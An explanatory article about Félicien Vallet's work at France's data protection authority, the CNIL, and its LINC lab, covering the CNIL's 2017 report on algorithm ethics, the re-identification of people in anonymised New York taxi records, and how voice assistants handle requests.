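# Félicien Vallet at the CNIL's LINC lab: early writing on algorithms, ethics and privacy

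## Who is Félicien Vallet, and what was his job at the CNIL before 2023?

Félicien Vallet is a French engineer who heads the artificial intelligence department at the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's data protection authority. He was writing for LINC, the CNIL's digital innovation laboratory, before that department existed. His work there includes interviews with researchers, a white paper on voice assistants and a series on the security of AI systems. Most of these texts do not represent the CNIL's own view, even though it published them, because of how the CNIL is organised.

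### The CNIL and its laboratory

In the 1970s the French government planned to give every citizen a unique number and use it to link all state records. According to the CNIL (2026), the plan, known as SAFARI, caused an outcry, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards. The commission recommended an independent oversight body, and the Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978 created one, the CNIL. Under the Act's first article, information technology must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. Vallet quotes this article in *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données*, the slides of a talk he gave in October 2024, and sees in it the idea, from 1978 onwards, of the CNIL as a regulator of algorithmic systems.

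The CNIL's decision-making body is the College, whose eighteen commissioners include four members of parliament and six representatives of the high courts. According to the CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025), neither ministers nor company directors can oppose the authority's action. The College meets once a week and spends much of its time on draft laws and decrees. The government must ask for the CNIL's opinion on certain projects but does not have to follow it, and the opinion neither authorises nor blocks a project. The CNIL (2026) reports that it issued 90 opinions on draft texts in 2025.

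The CNIL can investigate companies and public bodies because of a complaint, a news story or its own yearly programme. It carried out 323 investigations in 2025, including 165 on site and 126 online. If inspectors find a breach, the Chair can close the case, issue a formal notice or send the matter to the restricted committee, a five-member panel with its own chair. That committee can fine an organisation up to 20 million euros or, for a company, up to 4% of its annual worldwide turnover. It imposed 83 sanctions in 2025, including 78 fines totalling about 487 million euros. There were 42 sanctions in 2023, according to Vallet's slides.

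LINC has none of these powers. The CNIL dates the launch of the lab's site to 2016, although its foresight booklets go back to 2012. LINC is a department inside the CNIL's technology directorate, and the CNIL's *Le LINC* (2026) describes its work as exploring new uses of data, talking to the people who build or study them, making tools, and running experiments. Some of the experiments are prototypes. The CNIL's *La bibliothèque du LINC* (2026) lists work on re-identifying people from location data, from 2017 and 2022, and a 2022 demonstrator for checking a user's age.

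The CNIL's *Terms of use* (2025) for the LINC site present the views published there as material for information and reflection that does "not necessarily reflect the official position of the CNIL". Other CNIL staff and outside experts can also write for the site. Only resolutions that the College adopts in plenary session bind the authority. A firm that designed its product around a LINC article would therefore be relying on an informed opinion rather than a commitment from the regulator. Views in an interview are even further from an official position, since they belong to the person answering the questions.

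### From talk shows to data protection

Vallet came to the CNIL from audio and video research. He earned an engineering degree from Télécom Paris in 2007 and a doctorate in computer science there in 2011, according to the OECD's *Félicien Vallet*, a profile for one of its expert groups on AI. He then worked as a researcher at the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), which keeps France's radio and television archives.

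His doctorate was on automatically structuring television talk shows. Much of that problem is working out who is speaking when, without a list of guests and with people talking over one another. This is useful to an archive with decades of broadcasts and too few people to catalogue them. Vallet was still working in this area when he, Uro and colleagues published *Speech Trax* (2016), which describes a system for tracking and indexing speakers in archive recordings.

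Before he wrote about voice assistants, Vallet had spent years building the kind of technique that makes them a privacy question. A program that finds every appearance of one voice in an archive can also pick a person out by voice, and the CNIL lists the voice, along with phone numbers and licence plates, among the things that can identify someone indirectly.

Vallet most likely moved from INA to the CNIL between mid-2016 and mid-2018. *Speech Trax* lists him at INA in May 2016, and his LINC author page includes an interview from June 2018. Neither that page nor his OECD profile gives the year he moved, and both list only his current title.

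Vallet's post before 2023 also has to be inferred. The OECD profile calls him a "regular contributor" to LINC, which sounds more like a colleague from another department than a member of the laboratory. LINC's staff page of July 2026 does not list him among its current or former members, but this is weak evidence because the page lists only one former member. The CNIL's retrospective of the laboratory (CNIL, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It credits the long series of technical articles to the Technological Expertise Department and the AI department. The AI department did not exist before 2023, so Vallet probably worked in Technological Expertise. Vincent Toubiana, who now runs LINC and also earned his doctorate at Télécom Paris, joined that department as an engineer in 2013.

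The CNIL was already dealing with a good deal of AI before 2023. In his slides, Vallet calls it a privileged observation post, and his examples include diagnostic aids for prostate cancer, the targeting of tax fraud, facial recognition in airports and the automatic scoring of video job interviews. Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe, then the CNIL's secretary-general, told Paris city councillors in September 2024 that well before ChatGPT, people were asking the CNIL what to do about cameras that analyse behaviour or software that sorts CVs, according to the transcript in Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2025). Neither man linked particular cases to Vallet.

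In January 2023 the CNIL (2023) announced a five-person AI department of lawyers and engineers, which Vallet heads.

### What he published

His author page on the CNIL's LINC site, *Félicien Vallet*, showed 28 items in June 2026. He wrote fewer than that himself, because many of the items are interviews and the page counts translations separately. For example, it counts one article by an outside researcher twice because LINC republished it in French and English.

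The pieces below carry his name either through the author page or, for the white paper, through the credits of the document itself.

- **4 June 2018:** an interview with Paul Francis, a computer scientist who works on anonymisation, about keeping data both anonymous and useful.
- **24 September 2018:** a republished article by Francis on anonymising records of New York taxi journeys, in French and English.
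- **27 September 2018:** an interview with Juan Carlos Zuniga and Mathieu Cunche on how bodies that set technical standards treat privacy.
- **11 October 2018:** an interview with Chloé Clavel of Télécom Paris on how well machines interpret emotions.
- **21 November 2018:** an interview with Glen Weyl, a researcher at Microsoft, on organising collectively to exercise rights online.
- **9 January 2019:** an interview with Ansgar Koene on children using services that adults designed for adults.
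- **September 2020, in English that November:** the CNIL's white paper on voice assistants, which he edited with Martin Biéri of LINC.

The white paper *On the record* (Biéri and Vallet, 2020) names Biéri and Vallet as its editors, with help from several colleagues. Vallet's role in the interviews is less certain. Their introductions say that "LINC" met the researcher, and the evidence that Vallet was the interviewer is that they appear on his author page. The recorded dates also differ slightly, as the English edition of the CNIL's *Félicien Vallet* page dates the Clavel interview to 15 October.

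The taxi article followed on from CabAnon, a LINC project on anonymising taxi data. An October 2017 progress report on the project appears on the author page of the CNIL's Vincent Toubiana, not Vallet's. Vallet's confirmed part is the later republication and the interview with Francis, and there is no good reason to credit him with the project.

The 2022 series on attacks against AI systems completes the body of work. Other people wrote the CNIL's 2017 report on the ethics of algorithms, which is often mentioned with it.

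### Algorithms, machine learning and the law on personal data

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions that turns an input into a result. A recipe is an algorithm, and so is the procedure for working out a tax bill from an income. A person has written down every step of both, so anyone who wants to know why a tax bill came to a certain sum can go back through the steps.

Machine learning replaces the written steps with examples. If a programmer wrote rules for recognising tigers in photographs, such as orange fur and black stripes, the rules would fail on white tigers, tigers half hidden in grass, and people in tiger costumes. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects many pictures and labels each one "tiger" or "not a tiger". The program starts with a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers. It classifies a picture, compares the result with the label, and adjusts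 the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the formula classifies most of the pictures correctly. The formula with its final numbers is called the model.

No programmer gave the model a rule about stripes. It can therefore handle cases that no programmer thought of, but it is also hard to work out afterwards why it gave a particular answer. What it recognises now depends on the choice of pictures, as it once depended on the rules. If every tiger in the collection stands in a jungle, the model may well have learned to recognise jungle rather than tigers.

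The adjusting stage is called training. In the next stage, called use or production, someone gives the model a new picture and it returns an answer, normally with its numbers fixed. For data protection these are separate operations, and they can affect different people. For example, a bank might train a model on the records of past customers and then apply it to a new one. The CNIL made the same distinction when it began work on training databases in January 2023, which covered design, data preparation and training but not production.

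The line between training and use is not absolute, though, because personal data used in training can reappear in a system's answers. Dutheillet de Lamothe gave the Paris councillors the example of an AI system trained on household water records that still included names. A user later asks about Madame Untel, the French equivalent of Mrs So-and-so, and the system gives her water consumption, address and meter code.

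Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable without being named. The CNIL gives the example of a woman who lives in a particular place, has a particular birthday and belongs to a particular association. Together, these facts may apply to only one person. Deleting the names from a file therefore does not take it outside the law, and much of the debate about anonymised data starts from this point.

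The main law here is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply across the European Union in May 2018, ten days before the earliest interview listed above. Three parts of it come up repeatedly in discussions of AI.

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The CNIL says the information must be relevant and "strictly necessary". This is difficult to apply to machine learning, because developers want a lot of data and often cannot tell beforehand which of it will help. The principle sets no maximum amount of data, but developers must have a reason for using each kind, and "it might improve the model" is a weak reason. Vallet's slides list what minimisation means in practice as the first of several new questions that AI raises for the CNIL.

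An impact assessment is a written study that an organisation must make before it starts any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. It describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to the people concerned, and sets out measures to reduce those risks. The organisation does the assessment itself and has to consult the regulator before processing starts only if the risk remains high despite these measures. The CNIL offers an online tool for making these assessments.

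Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of credit would. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary to a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in, give their view and contest the outcome. A decision falls outside the article if an official weighs the computer's recommendation and sometimes overrules it. European regulators still treat a decision as solely automated if the official simply approves whatever the computer recommends.

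In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, working with the CNIL, fined two Uber companies 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions about individual drivers. According to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*, the case began with a collective complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, brought to the CNIL in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. They complained, among other things, that automated decisions had disconnected drivers from the platform, some permanently.

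## What did the CNIL's 2017 debate on algorithms conclude, and did Vallet contribute?

The CNIL's 2017 debate ended in a report that proposed two principles for algorithms, loyalty and vigilance, and six recommendations for putting them into practice. Vallet has no documented role in the debate, but it is context for his work because several of its questions, such as what happens when machines read people's emotions, come up again in his interviews.

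### How the debate worked

The Digital Republic Act of October 2016 tasked the CNIL with leading a reflection on the ethical and social questions that digital technology raises. The CNIL chose algorithms as its subject for 2017. It invited any interested organisation to hold an event and send in an account of it, rather than appointing a committee of experts. Between March and October, 60 partners held 45 events, 27 of them in Paris, and about 3,000 people came, according to the report on the debate, *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans keep the upper hand?") (Demiaux and Si Abdallah, 2017).

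The partners were self-selected, and some had an interest in the outcome. They included a human rights association, the national bar council, the insurers' federation and Microsoft. The think tank Renaissance Numérique produced its contribution on AI and employment, *L'éthique dans l'emploi à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017), with the French arm of the recruitment company Randstad. The events are therefore good evidence of organised groups' concerns in 2017, but not of French public opinion.

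The CNIL drew on a January 2017 poll in which the polling company IFOP questioned a representative sample of 1,001 adults. Of these, 83% had heard of algorithms and 52% did not know precisely what they were. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points.

The CNIL also held a day of discussion in Montpellier on 14 October 2017 with 37 citizens recruited through an open call. They learned what algorithms are, worked through four case studies and drafted recommendations. The share who thought algorithms were rather a source of error rose from 23% at the start to 32% at the end, a difference of about three people. No whole number out of 37 gives 23%, so probably not everyone answered the first time. Even if the CNIL had chosen the 37 at random, the margin of error on the final figure would be around 15 points. There was also no comparison group, and a day spent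 on ethical problems might make anyone a little more worried.

A panel like this is more useful for its arguments than for its percentages, because an argument can be good regardless of how many people make it. Some participants in Montpellier, for example, made the good point that the state's university admissions algorithm served as a scapegoat, shielding the people who made political choices from the people who complained about them.

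### The six ethical issues

The report's main example for its first issue, the delegation of decisions to machines, is the admissions algorithm APB, on which about 808,000 people registered in 2017. When some popular courses had too many applicants, APB drew lots, and the public argument was mostly about the algorithm. Demiaux and Si Abdallah argue that the lottery was a political choice, because the government could have let universities select their students or paid for more places. The state's open-data team later examined the code and found that the developers had recorded which official instruction was behind each change. Responsibility had only moved to an earlier, less visible stage.

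The report illustrates bias and discrimination with a free one-day delivery service that Amazon launched in American cities. Amazon gave its algorithm no data on race. The algorithm excluded areas with little prospect of profit, and in six large cities those areas were disproportionately Black. Banks had refused for decades to lend to Black residents there, so the algorithm reproduced an old discrimination without anyone intending it.

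Personalisation can also damage arrangements that depend on treating people as a group. Insurance works partly because people don't know which of them will fall ill. An insurer that could predict this might charge each person a separate price. Some insurers had reportedly noticed that customers who buy felt pads for their furniture legs drive more carefully than average, which could justify a discount. Florence Picard of the Institut des actuaires, the French actuaries' body, doubted that insurers would personalise prices very far, because the more finely they divide their customers, the more likely they are to misjudge the risk.

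The conflict between data minimisation and machine learning is hardest to resolve in medicine. Precision medicine compares a patient with many similar patients, but the method sets no clear limit on whether doctors should collect only medical records or also genomes and details of diet and housing. Philippe Besse, a mathematician in Toulouse, thought that France's national health database already held enough data for the progress that biology would allow. The report does not settle how to balance data minimisation with machine learning.

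Another case concerns the quality and relevance of data, and here more data would have helped. An American authority used software to rate teachers by their pupils' progress, and dismissed some who had excellent local reputations. Each rating rested on a few dozen pupils at most, and illness, family trouble and many other things also affect a child's results. The scores therefore had no statistical value, but they made the dismissals look objective.

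The last issue, human identity, is the report's most speculative. Its example is robots that detect people's emotions. Ageing societies may be tempted to use them to care for the elderly, though a care home that buys robots is also deciding how much to spend on staff. People readily attribute feelings to robots, and a machine that detects emotions could exploit this.

### Why an accurate detector can accuse mostly innocent people

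The report's clearest piece of reasoning is in an annex on policing and security. It comes from Gilles Dowek, a computer scientist and member of CERNA, a French commission on research ethics in digital science. He imagines an algorithm that looks for terrorists in a population of 60 million and is wrong only once in 100 cases. Suppose that 1,000 of the 60 million really are terrorists. The algorithm wrongly flags

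60,000,000 × 1/100 = 600,000 people.

It also flags the 1,000 terrorists, which makes 601,000 suspects. The chance that any one of them is a terrorist is

1,000 ÷ 601,000 ≈ 0.17%, or one in 601.

Dowek rounds a little, since a detector with this error rate would also miss about ten of the terrorists, but this hardly changes the result. Because terrorists are so rare, the one per cent of innocent people wrongly flagged far outnumber the terrorists correctly flagged. To bring false alarms down to the number of true ones, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 60,000.

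The detector could still be useful. Before the search, one person in 60,000 was a terrorist, and among the people flagged it is one in 601, so investigators have a field a hundred times smaller. A second test with the same accuracy would cut the innocent suspects to about 6,000, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, and they probably would not be if the two systems used similar data. Meanwhile, the state has put 600,000 innocent people under suspicion and has to find the staff to check them. The calculation does not rule out algorithmic screening, but we learn very little from "99% accurate" until we know how rare the target is.

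### Loyalty

In 2014 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to the government, proposed a principle of loyalty for online platforms that rank or list content. A platform would have to rank content in good faith, without using the ranking for purposes unrelated to its users' interests, and tell users its ranking criteria. Under the 1978 Act, a person could ask how an algorithm worked. The loyalty principle would require the platform to explain without being asked, and would also limit its choice of criteria.

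Demiaux and Si Abdallah extend the principle to all algorithms, including those that process no personal data. A program that advises doctors, for example, should not give too much weight to keeping hospital beds full. They also extend the principle to cover the interests of citizens and whole communities, as well as those of consumers. A news feed might please each of its readers but still leave them with too few shared facts for a political debate.

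The wider version of the principle fills a gap in the law. An algorithm that planned the menus of every school canteen in France could ruin some farmers, yet data protection law would not apply if the algorithm used no personal data. But the wider version is vague. An algorithm's criteria must not conflict "too head-on" with "certain" major collective interests, and the report does not specify which interests these are or who decides. The CNIL's English press release, *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017), adds that "the users' interest must prevail in any case", which is hard to reconcile with a principle meant to protect other people too.

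The report itself raises a more serious objection. When people call an algorithm loyal, they normally mean that its designers are. But the designers of a machine-learning system may not understand why it gives the answers it does, and it may discriminate without their knowledge, so their good faith may not be enough. Demiaux and Si Abdallah respond by judging loyalty by effects rather than intentions. They say a loyal algorithm should not create, reproduce or strengthen discrimination, even without its designers' knowledge. They admit that nobody can fully specify in advance what else it should avoid.

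### Does vigilance answer the objection?

Vigilance is meant to deal with this. It is a duty to keep questioning what the system does, and it falls on everyone along the chain, from the people who collect the data and train the model to the buyer and the final user. The report gives three reasons for it: learned models can behave unpredictably, each person in a long chain sees only a small part of it, and people trust computers too much.

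It answers part of the objection, because nobody has to understand a model's internal workings to check its results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the International Computer Science Institute created 17,000 artificial web users and found that Google's advertising system showed the women among them fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. They could not establish whether the advertisers or the algorithm had caused the difference. A company could run the same kind of test on its own product every month.

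The method fails when nobody knows what to test for, or when the results cannot show a failure. The report gives the example of predictive policing, where software sends patrols to places with a high predicted risk of crime. The prediction looks right if a patrol finds a crime, but if it finds none, the patrol seems to have deterred one, so police officers could watch such a system for years without learning whether it works.

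It is also odd to address a dilution of responsibility with a duty that falls on everybody, because a data scientist can assume that the buyer is being vigilant, and the buyer can assume the same of the data scientist. The report's less prominent proposal, that anyone who deploys an algorithm should have to state who is responsible for what, seems more likely to help. Vigilance makes loyalty testable for harms that someone can name and measure, but the objection still applies to other harms.

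### Human intervention, intelligibility and the six recommendations

French law had restricted fully automated decisions since 1978, as the GDPR does now, but according to the report, exceptions have greatly weakened the rule. The report describes how the CNIL in 1981 rejected GAMIN, a health ministry system for identifying children at psychological or social risk from 70 pieces of data, although the ministry had promised human involvement. It raises the question of whether the CNIL would decide the same way in 2017.

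The report itself suggests thinking about human intervention collectively. If a person must properly review every decision, there is often little point in automating. People could instead meet from time to time to examine the system's settings and a series of its decisions. This could catch patterns that no single case reveals. It would do much less for an applicant wrongly refused a loan, so it looks better as an addition to individual review than as a replacement. The report leaves room for reviewing every decision in sensitive fields such as health.

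On transparency, the report favours making algorithms intelligible over publishing their source code, which most people cannot read and which can help others game the system. The sociologist Dominique Cardon said at the launch that people need to understand what goes into an algorithm, what comes out and what it is for. This is achievable for a system like APB but harder for machine learning, on which participants in the debate disagreed. IBM said it could control the logic of its Watson system because it supervised the training, while researchers, notably from CERNA, said nobody could yet explain the results of the newest learning algorithms.

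The six recommendations are:

1. Train designers, professional users and citizens in the ethics of algorithms.
2. Make systems understandable, and give the public a named team to contact about each one.
3. Design systems that leave people more control, for example by letting school leavers try out different choices on APB before submitting their real ones.
4. Set up a national platform for auditing algorithms.
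5. Fund research on ethical AI, including a national project using data that citizens volunteer.
6. Strengthen ethics within companies, for example through ethics committees.

The audit platform is the most concrete recommendation. Other regulators were already turning to the CNIL because they had no means of examining an algorithm. The platform would pool the state's experts, who could test a system with fictitious profiles when reading its code was impractical. Public inspectors or state-approved private firms could carry out the audits. The report leaves open whether most of its recommendations should be legal duties or voluntary, so a company could agree with nearly all of it without changing its practices.

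### Claims that AI could endanger humanity

Demiaux and Si Abdallah excluded "strong AI" from the debate, using the term for systems that could become fully autonomous and even turn against people. They linked the fear of such systems to Hollywood, to older myths such as Frankenstein, and to public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They wrote that leading computer scientists, including Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, were sceptical. They also repeated the accusation that some people in the AI industry were exaggerating a distant danger to draw attention away from discrimination and the misuse of personal data.

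The accusation may be fair to some companies, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The report's account of AI also relies on the idea that researchers had given up on general intelligence and turned to narrow tasks such as chess or image recognition. The field has since changed direction. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with an advisory panel from 30 countries, is entirely about general-purpose AI. It lists loss of human control among the risks. It reports that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it grave enough to prepare for. It concludes that the systems of the time could not yet cause it.

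Bengio's group thus treated what the CNIL had set aside as an open question. They also covered bias and privacy in the same document, which is some evidence that attention to one kind of harm need not come at the expense of the other.

### What became of the proposals

The CNIL presented the report on 15 December 2017. The guests included Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament who was then leading a mission on France's AI strategy for the prime minister. The mission's report, *For a Meaningful AI*, cites the CNIL's report in a footnote on a page about a new committee to advise the state on matters such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

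The clearest trace of the debate is a change in the English translation of its two principles. One version of the CNIL's English press release translates them as "loyalty" and "vigilance", and another as "fairness" and "continued attention and vigilance". The second wording also appears in the CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018), which announced the full English text in May 2018 and mentioned a conference of the world's data protection commissioners that October. At that conference, the commissioners adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI, which the CNIL had helped to draft. Its first two principles are fairness, including effects on groups and society, and "continued attention and vigilance". The declaration was not binding, but it introduced the CNIL's two principles to regulators in many countries.

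France has built parts of the audit platform. In 2020 the government created PEReN, a team of data scientists who help ministries and regulators analyse digital platforms. In 2025 it added INESIA, which coordinates existing public bodies that evaluate the safety of AI models. Neither has a general mandate to audit any algorithm that affects the public, and France could have created both without the CNIL's report, since several regulators already felt the need for them. The CNIL returned to discrimination in 2020 with the Defender of Rights, France's equality watchdog. According to Digital Watch's *CNIL published recommendations on algorithms and discrimination*, the two bodies called for greater awareness among professionals, more transparency and advance assessments of discriminatory effects.

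Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to override or stop the system, and must be made aware of the tendency to trust it too much, which was one of the CNIL's reasons for vigilance. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit. Many bodies had asked for human oversight by the time the Act was adopted, so the CNIL's report was at most one influence among several.

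### Vallet's part

According to the title page, Victor Demiaux wrote the report with help from Yacine Si Abdallah. Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, then the CNIL's chair, signed the preface. Vallet's name does not appear in the report's chapters, footnotes or sector-by-sector annexes. Three months after the report, Peugeot (2018) spoke for the CNIL on the same ethical issues in *Données massives et algorithmes*, slides for the French statistical society.

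Vallet may still have been at INA at the time of the debate. To illustrate learning from unlabelled data, a footnote in the report uses a common example in the field, separating the voices of different speakers in a radio programme. This is very close to his doctoral subject, but it isn't evidence that he contributed. LINC's part is easier to document, because the report quotes the lab's 2017 booklet on smart cities on how a navigation app such as Waze can work against a city's traffic policy.

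## What did he publish on anonymised data and voice assistants?

Vallet mostly published other people's arguments about anonymised data, through interviews and one republished article. He wrote more himself about voice assistants, including two LINC articles in May and June 2019, before he edited the white paper with Martin Biéri. Both subjects involve the problem that a record can identify someone even after its holder has removed the name.

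### Why taxi records without names still identify people

In 2014 Chris Whong, an urban planner, obtained New York's taxi records from the city and put them online. The files recorded the time and place of each pick-up and drop-off for more than 173 million journeys, according to Privacy International's *Improperly anonymised taxi logs pose reidentification risks*. They did not name the passengers, and a code replaced each taxi's licence number. A software engineer, Vijay Pandurangan, then showed that the records still revealed the identities of drivers and customers, according to Carnot TSN's *Is anonymized data worthless?* (2018).

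The code was a hash, the output of a fixed scrambling procedure. The procedure is hard to reverse, but there are so few possible taxi licence numbers that a computer can scramble them all and look for matches.

The passengers were exposed differently, through the time and place of their pickups. If a photographer snapped an actor getting into a cab outside a hotel at 11.42 pm, probably only one record would match that place and minute, and it would also give the destination. The release had revealed the movements of famous passengers, and LINC's *CabAnon* (2017) gives this as one reason for choosing the New York data for its own experiment.

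Vallet (2019) interviewed Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Andrea Gadotti, privacy researchers at Imperial College London, in *Moving beyond de-identification will allow us to find a balance*. They said that in a dataset of 1.5 million people, four random times and places were enough to pick out one person 95% of the time. A colleague or a former partner could easily know four such points.

### What each protection cost

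LINC set up CabAnon to test the belief that data can be either anonymous or useful but not both. The team first replaced exact coordinates with areas roughly equivalent to postcodes, as Uber did with its own data. Exact times could still single out a journey, so Toubiana (2017) also rounded the times into slots in *CabAnon*.

He then applied a rule called k-anonymity, with k set at ten. He kept a journey only if at least ten journeys began in its starting area and time slot, and at least ten ended in its destination area and time slot. Shorter slots keep more detail about time but leave fewer journeys in each group, so more of them are deleted.

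| Protection | Share of journeys kept |
|---|---|
| Groups of ten, 30-minute slots | 95% |
| Groups of ten, 15-minute slots | 92% |
| Groups of ten, 5-minute slots | 81% |
| Groups of ten, 5-minute slots, l-diversity of 2 | 46% |
| Groups of ten, 5-minute slots, l-diversity of 3 | 29% |

The last two rows address a weakness in k-anonymity. If ten people leave an area at about the same time and all go to the same place, anyone who saw one of them leave knows where that person went. L-diversity requires the journeys in a group to have several destinations.

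But the code that Toubiana published instead keeps a journey only if enough others share both its start and its end. Three passengers who all travelled from one area to the same clinic would have their journeys kept, although their destination is obvious. The heavy losses in the last two rows therefore result from hiding a whole journey among identical ones. Real l-diversity would probably have discarded fewer journeys, since taxis from a busy area go to many places. His summary also puts the share of discarded journeys between 5% and 60%, but the strictest setting discards 71%.

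These percentages count the surviving records but give little indication of whether they are still useful. Hary (2017), in *[Cabanon] Can anonymised data still be useful?*, examined this by imagining a company that wants to run shuttles from public transport stations to people's homes. With the blurred data, she could see that some taxis left busy parts of Manhattan for Brooklyn and Queens at 2 am, and she picked two stations where a shuttle might find customers. Planning roadworks would need street-level data, and cutting the waiting time for a cab would need data in close to real time.

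The shuttle example shows that coarse data can answer a coarse question. Hary did not repeat the exercise with the original records, so her view that they would not necessarily have led to better stations is a reasonable guess rather than a result. Her proposal doesn't depend on it. She suggests that a city could publish the anonymised version for everyone and give more detailed versions only to users who accept limits on how they use them.

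### Can anonymity be very good and the statistics still useful?

Paul Francis, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, thinks data can be well anonymised and still be useful for analysis. He told Vallet (2018), in *We can achieve very good anonymity and still provide useful analytics*, that academics had become too afraid of failure. Many had retreated to differential privacy, a mathematical measure under which each new release of data reduces privacy, and he thought the resulting tools had very little practical use.

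His alternative, Diffix, leaves the original database intact. Analysts query it through Diffix, which adds some random error to each answer and withholds any result based on too few people. Because Diffix adjusts the error to each question, nobody has to decide in advance how much detail to remove from the data.

Francis (2018), in *[CabAnon] Anonymity vs Usability, Another shot at Anonymizing the NYC taxi dataset*, tried this on the taxi records. Travel times to LaGuardia airport and the number of days a year that drivers worked came out roughly the same as in the raw data. Diffix withheld the figure for the two drivers who had worked every day, though Francis mentions them in the article. He could map pick-ups to within about ten metres, but at full precision Diffix would have removed more than 90% of the locations.

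However, he had set Diffix to protect drivers, and much of the scandal had been about passengers. Diffix showed a location only if a minimum number of different drivers, four on average, had picked someone up there. A passenger who takes a cab from home every morning will have far more than four drivers in a year, so Diffix could show the location of her home.

Francis also had a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Aircloak, the company that developed Diffix with his group. To his credit, he objected when Vallet used the word "guarantee", because Diffix was too complex for a mathematical proof. Aircloak instead offered up to $5,000 to anyone who could break it. Between December 2017 and May 2018, 35 people asked for accounts and sent over 30 million queries. Two attacks succeeded, one by singling out an individual and the other by linking records about the same person. Francis said his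 team knew how to fix both weaknesses. A bounty like this is good evidence that the designers take attacks seriously, but it cannot show that there are no other weaknesses.

De Montjoye and Gadotti gave Vallet a more general reason for doubt. An analyst can combine the answers to a series of harmless-looking questions. For example, she might ask how many drivers worked more than 300 days, then ask the same about all drivers except one. The difference between the answers shows whether that driver worked more than 300 days. Random error in the answers obscures the difference, but she may still be able to work it out by asking hundreds of related questions. Gadotti, de Montjoye and colleagues had already published an attack of roughly this kind on Diffix in 2018.

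The two sides are closer than this suggests. De Montjoye and Gadotti were working on OPAL, which also keeps the data on a protected server and returns answers about groups. OPAL supplements its software by limiting the number of queries, logging them, and having an ethics board vet the partners and their algorithms. Francis's claim looks right for broad statistics given to supervised analysts, but much weaker for a service that anyone can query freely.

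Francis's side somewhat overstated the significance of the republication. Saarland Informatics Campus' *French Data Protection Authority CNIL Republishes Francis' Article* announced that the CNIL had recognised the benefits of Diffix. LINC had republished the article with a friendly introduction, which is well short of a regulator's approval.

### Standards, children, data unions and emotions

The other interviews of this period are about problems that people can't solve just by being careful. In an interview with Vallet (2018), *Privacy issues are still not systematically considered by all Standards Developing Organizations*, Mathieu Cunche, a computer scientist in Lyon, gave the example of Wi-Fi. Every Wi-Fi device has an identifier called a MAC address, which it broadcasts unencrypted even when it is only looking for a network. Companies used these addresses to track people's movements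 without their consent. Manufacturers had found ways to disguise the address, but the full Wi-Fi standard did not yet include them.

Cunche argued that engineers have to deal with privacy before they publish a standard, because devices already in use may be impossible to update. Juan Carlos Zuniga, a standards expert at the network company Sigfox, added that companies drive much of the work on standards and often see no direct benefit in privacy. Academics and campaign groups do care, Cunche said, but they struggle to pay for the constant international meetings. Progress has been slow, and Andersdotter (2021), in *MAC address randomization*, still listed long-lasting identifiers such as MAC addresses among the main causes of location tracking.

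Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham similarly complained that adults design online services for adults, although teenagers use them heavily. He told Vallet (2019), in *Young users are exposed to services built by adults*, that the debate should go beyond data collection to how algorithms use the data to decide what people see. His project ran "youth juries", two-hour sessions in which 13- to 17-year-olds discussed cases and recommended rules for social media. Koene described the method at length but not what the teenagers recommended, so it's hard to judge how much the juries added. He was also helping the British regulator gather evidence for a code on designing services for children that would take account of how their needs change with age.

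Glen Weyl's answer was for people to organise collectively. A year later, in The Jakarta Post's *Should people be paid for sharing their personal data online* (2019), he explained that they might join "data unions" and demand payment from the companies that use their data to build AI. A million people withholding their data together might have the bargaining power that one person lacks. Such a union would do more to get its members paid than to protect their privacy, since they would still be handing over their data.

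The interview with Chloé Clavel is the most directly related to voice assistants. Its title gives her view that machines do "not yet" interpret emotions better than humans. In an extract that Biéri and Vallet reprinted, she explains that a machine works from very basic material, such as sound samples. Fear raises the pulse and dries the mouth, which makes the voice louder, higher and faster. Sadness and boredom tend to have the opposite effect. A program can measure these changes, but a loud, fast voice could also belong to someone shouting over a vacuum cleaner. Clavel says that researchers still disagree about what an emotion is.

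### What happens when someone speaks to an assistant

Biéri and Vallet describe how the voice assistant in a smart speaker handles a request like "Is the 7.43 train running?"

Before she speaks, the device is on standby. Its microphone is on, and it holds the last few seconds of sound in temporary memory while it checks for the wake word, the phrase that activates it. This check runs on the device, which does not store the sound. When she says the wake word, the device starts sending the sound it picks up, usually to the company's servers, which often check the wake word a second time. If she has registered her voice, the system may also identify which member of the household is talking.

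Software then turns her speech into text. Other software identifies what she wants (train information) and the details (the 7.43) and looks up the answer in an outside source. For other requests, this source might be her diary or her bank account. The system composes a sentence, converts it into speech and returns to standby.

After someone asks a voice assistant a question, the company may hold a recording, a transcript and an entry in the user's account history. One question about a train reveals little, but many questions together can reveal the user's bedtime, heating settings and taste in music. The company can also send recordings to the wrong person by mistake. In 2018 a German customer asked Amazon for his own data and received someone else's Alexa recordings.

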